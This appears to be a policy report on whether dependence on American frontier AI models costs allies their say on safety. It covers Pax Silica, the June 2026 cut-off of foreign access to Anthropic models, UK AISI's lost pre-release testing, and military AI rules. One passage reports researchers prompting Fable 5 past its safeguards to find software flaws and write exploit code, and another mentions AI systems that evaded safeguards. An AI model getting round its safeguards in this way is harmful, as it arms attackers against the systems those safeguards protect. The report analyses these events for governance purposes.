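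Pax Silica has produced several announcements and few confirmed results. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The administration also hopes to attract investors such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

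The most developed project is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk and let approved cargo through faster. A later phase would extend it to India and other countries. In August, the State Department invited applications for awards of up to $50 million each and closed the competition eight days later. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner or any spending. Bean thinks tracking cargo in real time could help enforce export controls on AI chips, which would make the project another security measure.

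The State Department has also worked with Stanford University on the Foundry School, which will train engineers, entrepreneurs and manufacturing leaders from member countries. The partners plan a curriculum that other institutions could adopt. The school could include safety more easily than any other Pax Silica project, since a course for AI engineers could teach them to test models for dangerous abilities. Its announced focus, however, is manufacturing and business skills.

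The Network moved faster because its members already employed people who could do the work and its exercises were cheap. Pax Silica's projects need congressional funding, private investment and construction, which take longer, so a slow first year does not prove that they will fail. Bean proposed a reasonable test: by the coalition's first anniversary on 12 December 2026, members should be able to point to firm investments, mineral contracts, construction or money in the American budget. A week before that date, the coalition's most recent addition was a proposal for five working groups.

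## Does dependence on American models cost allies their say on safety?

The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration promised to try to give trusted partners the full range of AI technology. In June 2026, six months after the first of them signed, the US government cut off all foreign access to the two newest Anthropic models overnight. British testers had helped check the safeguards on one of those models, but Britain had no more say in the decision than any other customer.

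### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic's Mythos models find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company therefore gives them only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries around the start of June. The US government intervened less than two weeks later.

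On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Three days later the company received a directive barring every foreign national from both models. The directive, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, applied to foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of Washington using its export-control powers this way.

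Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it says that researchers at CAISI also considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

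American organisations got their access back first. On 26 June the government let some of them use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign customers had gone without it for 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign Glasswing partners may have waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic was still discussing their access with officials on 30 June, and when it announced the next day that both models were back, it gave no separate date for these partners.

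The suspension of foreign access applied to only some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working, so institutions that already had an earlier version of Mythos may have kept it.

In late June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The administration later lifted this restriction too.

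By 15 June, Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). If Britain got one for Fable 5, it made no practical difference, because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone and later restored it everywhere on the same day.

### The testers lose access

The June directive interrupted access for British users, but UK AISI had already done its work on Fable 5. In September the institute itself lost access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time.

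Two weeks later, it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official, who justified the request by noting that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's weeks of testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in the spring. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it had previously left UK AISI enough time for testing.

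| Model | What foreign users or testers lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All use | 12 June to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Use by approved partners abroad | From 12 June; Anthropic announced its return on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Use by anyone outside a small approved group | From late June until Washington lifted the restriction |
| Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI's testing before release | Reported on 9 September |
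| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | UK AISI's testing before release, reportedly | All three came out on 22 September |

The policy lasted about a month. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, and he confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). But the reversal came too late for the models released in September, which UK AISI could study only after their public release.

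*Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as a system of patronage that depended on American companies and, as British officials had come to suspect, on the American government. The October reversal restored the access but did not change the system. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the institute could again see unreleased models from companies including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. If that account is right, British officials had needed Washington's consent to test models developed partly in their own capital.

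### Why a voluntary review looks like a licence

Ten days before the June cut-off, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of powerful models. It called for a voluntary process for developers to share such models with the government up to 30 days before a wider release, and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Later that month, OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But the company was already holding back GPT-5.6.

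*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, calls the result licensing in practice. Under a licence, a company needs the government's permission to sell, and the government can refuse it or limit who may buy. The US government did both in June. It used an export order to withdraw Anthropic's two newest models, which were already on the market, and it chose the first users of a third model, GPT-5.6. The developer of GPT-5.6 could in theory have refused the government's request, but the order against Anthropic had just made refusal risky.

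Anthropic and OpenAI once chose for themselves which trusted organisations got their most powerful models. They now need the US government's approval for these lists under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to a CNBC report summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this.

An ordinary licensing law would probably suit the allies better, because its criteria and deadlines would be published and foreign governments could see what a model had to pass. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models but calling for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". In August officials met technology companies to settle the details of the review, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before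 release* (2026) said it was unclear whether the White House would publish them. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The August plan covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Allies can therefore still download open models without waiting for Washington, but they get no American safety check on those models.

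### Sharing the tests or waiting for the result

Britain has helped test American models but has not shared in the decisions that follow. Before Fable 5's launch, UK AISI, the US government and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. The American government then withdrew the model over a weakness that Amazon had reported. When Anthropic repaired the safeguards, CAISI tested the new version. Anthropic's account of the repair does not mention UK AISI.

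The promises Anthropic made to end the dispute also favour Washington. The company offered American agencies earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside their evaluators, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their research. It hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination, but offered no foreign institute the same terms.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. This is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, but British hospitals often use the same software. If American officials take most of the 30 days before a release, UK AISI gets only the days that remain, and in September it apparently got none. The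 public, including any attackers, then had the new models as soon as British testers did.

Other partners have even less of a role in the process. Anthropic's list of those who tested Fable 5 before launch includes only one foreign government body, UK AISI. Japan's institute, which has taken part in the Network's exercises, is not on the list, and neither is any body from India or the UAE. These countries have to wait for American testing, though it may still protect them. Helberg said in June that the administration managed releases carefully so that "friends and partners around the world" would not come under attack. In October, Trump's new AI task force also told developers that they must report security incidents with their models. Partners benefit from such rules but did not help write them, and Washington can drop the rules without consulting them.

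### Carnegie's four futures

How much this matters depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors build four scenarios by varying the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

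In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy. They learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, and the American lead in chips keeps China behind. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Allied governments might get special access for some agencies, but the public would not. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this world in the events of June.

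In the small-gap scenarios, Washington has much less control over its partners, because a country that loses an American model can easily switch to another. The countries that use AI best gain the most if progress is slow, but they have to reorganise their economies quickly if it is fast.

Alternatives to American models improved quickly in 2026, but how far they trailed depended on the task. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what had alarmed officials about Fable 5, but in July its successor, Kimi K3, fell well short of the strongest models in the British and American hacking tests. A ministry that wants help drafting letters could manage if it were cut off from American models, while a cybersecurity agency would notice the loss immediately.

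The scenarios describe the world as a whole, so a country can't choose one. But the four partners would fare very differently in them.

Japan has the strongest bargaining position in Chokepoint World because it supplies machines and materials that American chipmakers need. According to the Carnegie analysis, this kind of leverage is useful in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. But Japan can hardly threaten the ally that defends it, so it would do better to offer reliable supply in return for a promise of access. In the small-gap worlds, its strengths in robotics and manufacturing would matter more.

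Britain would do best under Tiered Access, where governments decide who gets the strongest models and trusted testers are useful. It can offer UK AISI's expertise, its intelligence ties and its authority over companies with offices in London. The October reversal suggests that Washington values at least some of this. In Chokepoint World, these assets could lose their value if CAISI became able to test models just as well alone. Forethought asks what Britain could realistically do if Washington refused it access, and admits that this is hard. It advises allies to help the United States beat China and to secure continued access in return.

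Under that bargain, a government that uses its influence to get the models has less left to demand safety tests of them.

India is strongest in the small-gap worlds. It can adapt open models, and its huge market and IT companies give American developers a reason to stay on good terms with it. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products on it for clients. India has little to offer in Chokepoint World, where a developer with an unmatched model would have plenty of other customers. India's practice of dealing with both blocs would help there only if China had a comparable model to sell.

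The UAE can bargain with electricity, money and data centres, all of which become more valuable if AI progress depends on huge amounts of computing. Fast progress would therefore suit it, but hosting a model does not give it the right to use that model. The June directive covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, and a similar order could bar Emiratis from using a model running in Abu Dhabi. The country's own Falcon models would offer some protection if they stayed close to American models in capability.

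Joshi (2026) argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, using the examples of India and the UAE, that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. This middle course would be much harder to maintain in Chokepoint World.

### The suspended British deal

Washington has also used AI cooperation as leverage in disputes that have little to do with AI. In December 2025, American officials reportedly suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and Britain had signed three months earlier. They wanted concessions in the wider trade talks and objected to Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards, though none of these disputes concerned the testing of frontier models.

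A year later the deal is still on hold. Britain has given up the memorandum's benefits, at least for now, to keep laws that Washington dislikes. This has done little harm to safety work, because the two countries' institutes kept testing together without the memorandum.

Britain has tolerated the frozen deal for a year, but it lobbied the White House within three days of losing access to Anthropic's models. This suggests that control over model access gives Washington much more influence over London than a memorandum does. Nobody has reported that American officials asked for a change in British safety policy in return for restoring access.

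### A letter about China

The other case of pressure concerns membership in China's rival framework. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read, according to Stanciuc. The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment rather than a "membership subscription". About a third of the recipients had not signed that declaration, only the looser June statement.

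Kazakhstan had prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June, to some fanfare in Washington, and then became the only country known to have joined the Chinese framework too. American officials had reason to worry, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, and China had already restricted such minerals during its tariff war with the United States.

China has promoted its own plans for governing AI since 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Beijing suggested basing in Shanghai. A country could join for many reasons, including technology, finance and a channel to the only government besides Washington that oversees a full range of frontier developers. That channel would be useful if a Chinese model caused an accident abroad.

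The letter would make that harder for America's partners, though less than its tone implies. Pax Silica is non-binding, so the State Department cannot legally enforce the choice. The letter also would not stop partners from meeting China at summits or the United Nations. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first. India, which in February signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and a summit declaration that China also endorsed, has the most to lose if Washington insists on a stricter separation.

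### Do shocks silence partners or push them to act?

Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The June episode supports this. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, 35 signatories endorsed the American statement on AI opportunity. The statement contained no request for control over access to American models, although the signatories had just seen how little they had. When reporters raised the restrictions that day, a State Department representative replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National.

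The clearest sign of self-restraint came in December, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the possible loss of frontier models as a reason not to require independent testing by law. Britain had already lost access to models twice in one year, in June and September, though neither time because of its own laws. Ministers could reasonably wonder how Washington or the developers would respond to a British law they disliked.

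Other governments became more outspoken. In September leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing, and in Paris in November nine governments promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The dates fit the idea that the interruption in access pushed them to act. But the September text cited AI systems that had evaded safeguards, and several alarming incidents had occurred over the summer, so the leaders may have been reacting more to the models than to Washington. Some of them would probably have called for testing even without the interruption.

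Britain's behaviour in October also suggests that dependence does not simply silence allies. Narayan had just persuaded Washington to restore UK AISI's access, yet he was willing to risk offending the White House. He planned to warn the next day that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce stricter duties on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The government was also seeking power to inspect foreign AI companies.

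These facts make sense if dependence limits what allies require of developers more than what they say. British ministers criticise developers, sign declarations and ask for global rules. But they hesitate to impose a legal duty that applies to American companies before a model's release, which is also the step most likely to lose them access to the model. Building their own testing capacity does not remove the problem, because UK AISI had the staff and the methods, and was already among the best-equipped institutes in the world, when it lost access to the models in September.

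A group of countries might be able to impose such a duty even though Britain will not do so alone, since withdrawing from all of them at once would be expensive for a developer. Until they try, the British proposal to inspect foreign AI companies is the best available test of whether dependence limits allies' say on safety. If ministers keep the proposal despite American objections, dependence has weakened their say less than Reynolds's remarks suggest. The case that Washington can veto its allies' safety rules will be much stronger if they drop it soon after another interruption in access.

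## Does defence cooperation spread rules on human control of weapons?

Allied armed forces shared rules long before AI safety institutes existed. NATO members agree on ammunition sizes, radio formats and ways of identifying friendly aircraft, partly to avoid firing on one another. The Pentagon wrote its first rules on autonomous weapons in 2012, more than a decade before there were any frontier model tests for other governments to copy. So if working with the United States spreads safety practices in any field, it should do so in defence.

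### What safety means for a weapon

Consider a hypothetical drone that patrols an area, searches for enemy radar trucks and attacks one without asking anybody. Four precautions would make it safer:

- *Legal review.* Before a ministry buys the drone, its lawyers ask whether troops could use it lawfully, for instance whether it can tell a radar truck from an ambulance with an aerial. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews. Britain, Japan and the UAE are parties to it. The United States and India are not, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.
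- *Testing.* Engineers try the drone against decoys, jamming and bad weather. They repeat the tests after each software update, because a retrained model may behave differently.
- *Human judgment.* A commander decides where, when and against what the drone may search. This need not mean approving every shot.
- *A way to stop it.* An operator can call off the attack, or the drone disarms itself when it leaves its area or loses contact.

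An arms sale can spread some precautions for human control much more easily than others. An off switch is part of the drone, so a foreign buyer gets it automatically. Legal review and a commander's judgment depend on the buyer's own lawyers, officers and procedures.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by themselves, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

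A new autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces receive it. They check that engineers have tested it under realistic conditions, that operators have clear ways to switch it on and off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for instructions. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

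The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as a defence official told Breaking Defense in 2023. That year's revision added a flowchart for programme managers and a working group to help them, but no major new limits.

A larger revision may follow. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The requirements described here are from the 2023 version. A partner that used that version as a model may have to decide whether to follow any changes.

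The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) calls it a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. But the memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and commanders remain accountable.

It also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American troops depend. Partners have the same worry about American suppliers. A British commander using American targeting software would want to know that neither the company nor the US government could turn it off during an operation.

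Experts disagree about how far the directive should reach. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that it should cover software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, as well as the drones themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. The directive's scope matters to allies because they may share targeting software even when they fly different aircraft. If the directive covers only the aircraft, the software could go without senior review.

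The Pentagon has struggled to carry out its own policies on responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. With so few staff, the office is unlikely to have had much time to teach its methods to partners.

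### Who joined the American declaration

The State Department tried to spread parts of the American approach through its non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in February 2023 and revised that November. Its ten measures include well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and senior review of the most consequential applications, according to a summary published by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that endorsing states should also ensure their armed forces adopt such principles.

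The wording of one American rule can be traced through NATO. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, one of which called for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 repeated this almost word for word, and the State Department used it again in 2023. Britain accepted it as a NATO member. This is good evidence that an American safety practice reached a partner's texts, but weak evidence that it changed the weapons themselves, since British engineers would probably have fitted an off switch anyway.

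Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries, including Britain and Japan, had joined the declaration by November 2023. The U.S. State Department's list (2023) did not include India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Bahrain, though also a looser partner, did join, and was to help chair the working groups that endorsers planned in March 2024. The declaration had 54 endorsers by then, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

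The February 2023 version of the US declaration on military AI proposed that states discuss how to apply its practices to their exports of military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Export conditions based on those practices could apply to a customer such as the UAE even without its endorsement of the declaration.

A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States, Britain, Japan and China endorsed the call to action there, but India did not. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which covered human control and testing. China and India did not endorse it.

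The United States also declined to sign at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Britain signed, as did Canada, France, Germany and South Korea, so it kept supporting practices close to those in the American declaration when the United States would not. This is some evidence that Britain has internalised the norm, although it gave up little by signing.

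### What shared projects require

Declarations matter less than what happens when two armed forces build or buy a weapon together. The table compares the partners' own rules with their main joint work.

| Partner | Own rules for military AI | Main joint work | Joint testing or review in public announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2022 policy; 2024 directive | AUKUS trials of AI and autonomy | Joint trials, but no joint legal review |
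| Japan | 2025 guidelines | Research with the US on AI for drones; a fighter with the UK and Italy | Joint research, but no common safety review |
| India | 2024 evaluation framework | Start-up and drone production programmes with the US | No common standard or review |
| UAE | No public counterpart to the American directive identified | Major Defense Partner status; easier drone exports | None |

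#### Britain and AUKUS

AUKUS is a security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its second part covers advanced technologies, including AI. In April 2023 the three countries held a trial at Upavon in England, where drones and ground vehicles worked together to detect and track military targets. According to the British government, the teams retrained AI models during flight and exchanged models. That December, the three defence ministers announced that they would use common algorithms on patrol aircraft to process data from sonar buoys.

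Engineers must agree on the data a model uses and on how to measure its mistakes before they can exchange it. These trials are therefore real joint testing, and stronger evidence than any declaration. But the announcements describe tests of how well the systems find targets. They do not mention a shared test of whether an operator can stop an attack, or a joint legal review before an attack.

Britain chose its main principles before the AUKUS trial. In June 2022 its Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement. AUKUS may have influenced a later internal directive, JSP 936, which made responsible use of AI mandatory across the ministry in November 2024 and required senior officers to take charge of it. Comparing the ministry's procedures before and after the trial would show more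 about that influence, especially if the later procedures cited an American test.

#### Japan's stricter rule

Japan's defence ministry published guidelines for AI-equipped defence systems in June 2025. Officials first decide whether a system is high-risk based on how much the AI affects its destructive power. High-risk systems then undergo a legal and policy review, which rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a technical review of matters such as reliability, safety and whether operators understand the system.

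Japan issued the guidelines about 19 months after endorsing the American declaration, so they may be a way of keeping that promise. They differ from the Pentagon's directive, which allows a lethal autonomous weapon if it passes review. Japanese officials seem to have adapted American practice to their country's more restrictive defence policy, as Acharya's theory of norm localisation would predict.

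In December 2023, Japan and the United States agreed to research AI for drones that could fly alongside Japan's next fighter. If this research leads to a weapon, Japan would have to apply its own review to it. The United States would then have to accept Japan's stricter limit for the shared design or build a separate version, so that limit could spread from Japan to the United States. The project's announcement did not describe a joint safety review, and there is too little public information to tell whether the engineers have agreed on one.

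Japan is developing the fighter itself with Britain and Italy. The treaty the three countries signed in December 2023 mainly sets up an organisation to run the programme. Any common rules they adopt for the aircraft's AI would spread among middle powers without the United States as a partner.

#### India's separate framework

India has many defence technology programmes with the United States but little visible shared review of them. INDUS-X, launched in June 2023, connects defence start-ups, investors and universities, and its organisers have discussed giving companies access to test ranges. In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Modi announced the Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance to expand production of autonomous systems. They also welcomed a partnership between the American company Anduril and India's Mahindra on maritime systems and AI-enabled defences against drones.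 Their statement covered development and production but set no common rule for deciding when a system was safe enough to use.

In October 2024 India's chief of defence staff launched the armed forces' own framework, Evaluating Trustworthy AI, whose principles include reliability, safety and transparency. These resemble American and NATO principles, but India had endorsed neither the American declaration nor the blueprint agreed in Seoul a month earlier. Indian officers most likely followed the international discussion and wrote their own version. Evidence that American buyers required INDUS-X companies to pass an evaluation would strengthen the case that defence cooperation spread these principles.

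#### The UAE and its drones

The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and promised joint training and exercises. Emirati officials later lobbied for trade terms like those India gained after receiving the same status, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in The Jerusalem Post.

In July 2026, a US export rule that eased sales of AI chips also ended restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes. Egan and colleagues explain that Americans may now support missile-related work there, and that companies can ship certain rockets and drones without a licence in some circumstances. None of the conditions they describe requires the Emirati armed forces to test an autonomous drone or keep a person in charge of its attacks.

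The Commerce Department justified the change partly by citing the UAE's commitment to prevent "the diversion and misuse" of American technology. Nothing in the announcement indicates that "misuse" includes a strike without proper human control, though the word could in principle cover one.

The 2015 US export policy for military drones required buyers to agree to follow international law and, where appropriate, to train operators to reduce the risk of unintended harm. Large armed drones also usually need separate State Department approval, and governments rarely publish the full terms of such sales. There is therefore too little public information to judge whether Emirati forces have privately accepted stricter terms. A sale contract that required testing of the drone's autonomous functions, or gave American officials the results, would be strong evidence that they had.

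### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that governments do not share a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

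There were two competing plans for talks on an AI weapons treaty before the November 2026 review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the discussion, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

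At the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding text (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to act immediately to preserve human control.

Countries at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could not agree to negotiate a treaty. After an all-night session that ended early on 21 November, they told experts to draft an international instrument by consensus. The work will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, considered this a minimal result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse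 in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, blamed Russian objections for the lack of a treaty mandate.

Before the conference, the United States had also tried to block binding rules, according to an earlier report by Bot Mutiny. The conference adopted its decision by consensus, so no roll call recorded where Britain, Japan, India and the UAE stood on the final text. None of the four was among the seven countries that wanted a draft treaty within a year.

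In 2023 Britain and Japan joined the United States and four other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles were based on existing humanitarian law and called for legal reviews and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. In a UN committee vote that November, Britain, Japan and the United States supported a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, India opposed it, and the UAE abstained. Britain and Japan therefore worked closely with American diplomats on these rules, but India and the UAE did not, despite their growing defence ties with the United States.

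The three allies' cooperation shows that Washington can help spread rules about human control, but also that it can help keep them weak, because the allies' joint draft relied largely on duties that states already had. The positions Britain and Japan take over the next two years will help show how much defence ties matter. If either supports a binding text that the United States still opposes, it will be hard to argue that those ties determine its position. American influence becomes a more likely explanation if both adopt the American objection after favouring a treaty.

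### Do shared operations force common standards?

Soldiers have reason to care how an ally's weapons behave. A British crew flying near an American autonomous drone needs to know how the drone recognises friendly aircraft, what it does when it loses contact and who can call it off. The crew can't learn this from a declaration. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. On this view, allies will test together because an unreliable weapon endangers their own troops.

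The MQ-9B, a large American drone, is a good precedent for spreading safety standards through defence cooperation. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, designed it to meet a NATO airworthiness standard and British certification rules, so that it could fly safely in the same airspace as civil aircraft. India, which is not in NATO, ordered 31 of the drones in 2024, and Japan, which is only a NATO partner, uses a maritime version. Both countries therefore got a design that reflects a NATO safety standard. However, that standard covers the drone's flight and not the decision to fire.

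Armed forces can also connect their systems without agreeing on how to control weapons. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources to show commanders where forces are. According to CSIS, its developers linked it to NATO standards only after it was working well. Those standards let different systems exchange information, but they do not specify whether a person must approve an attack based on that information.

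War makes delay more dangerous. CSIS notes that drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants American forces to start experimenting now, but it also calls for mature evaluation of how these systems fail. The risk is that commanders adopt the weapons first and postpone the evaluation.

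The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command will face that choice. Under a memo of 30 November, it is planned to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The near-term milestones reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not a testing standard for allies. Congress could add its own rules, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on one attempt in July.

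Secrecy is harder to overcome than haste, because a test report that helps an ally understand when a drone fails could also help an enemy defeat it. The June memorandum orders standard testing methods for national security AI, but allows officials to classify them. Its only instruction about working with allies concerns threats from foreign AI, and it includes no plan to share the tests. Britain is more likely than the other three partners to see classified methods, since it belongs to both AUKUS and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. India and the UAE may have to rely on what the seller tells them.

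Public evidence partly supports the claim that shared operations create common standards. Allies agree on practices that let their equipment fly and communicate together, and AUKUS shows that they can test AI jointly. There is no public example of a partner changing its rules on human control because a joint project with the United States required it. Such an agreement could exist in a classified annex, so its absence from public documents is weak evidence that cooperation has had no effect. Publishing the test procedure for one shared system, without the results, would let outsiders see whether allies test the ability to shut a weapon off as carefully as they test its targeting.

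## Have partner countries adopted safety rules at home, and because of whom?

Armed forces keep many of their rules on AI secret, but governments publish their laws on civilian AI and usually debate them first. In early December 2026, none of the UK, Japan, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia had a law requiring developers to test a frontier model before release. The UK, Japan and India were considering stricter rules, and Japan, a US treaty ally, had gone furthest.

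### What is in force

The table adds South Korea and the European Union, which also work closely with Washington but have binding AI laws.

| Government | Binding duties on frontier developers | Government testing of frontier models | Duty to report AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None specific to AI | Yes, if developers agree | None specific to AI; under consideration |
| Japan | A duty to cooperate with the government, without penalties | An institute that cannot demand models | None; proposed |
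| India | None specific to AI | An institute, but no known tests of frontier models | Cyberattacks only |
| UAE | None known | None known | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | None known | None known | None known |
| South Korea | Yes, for models above a high computing threshold | An institute, working with developers | No general duty, but developers of the largest models submit safety results |
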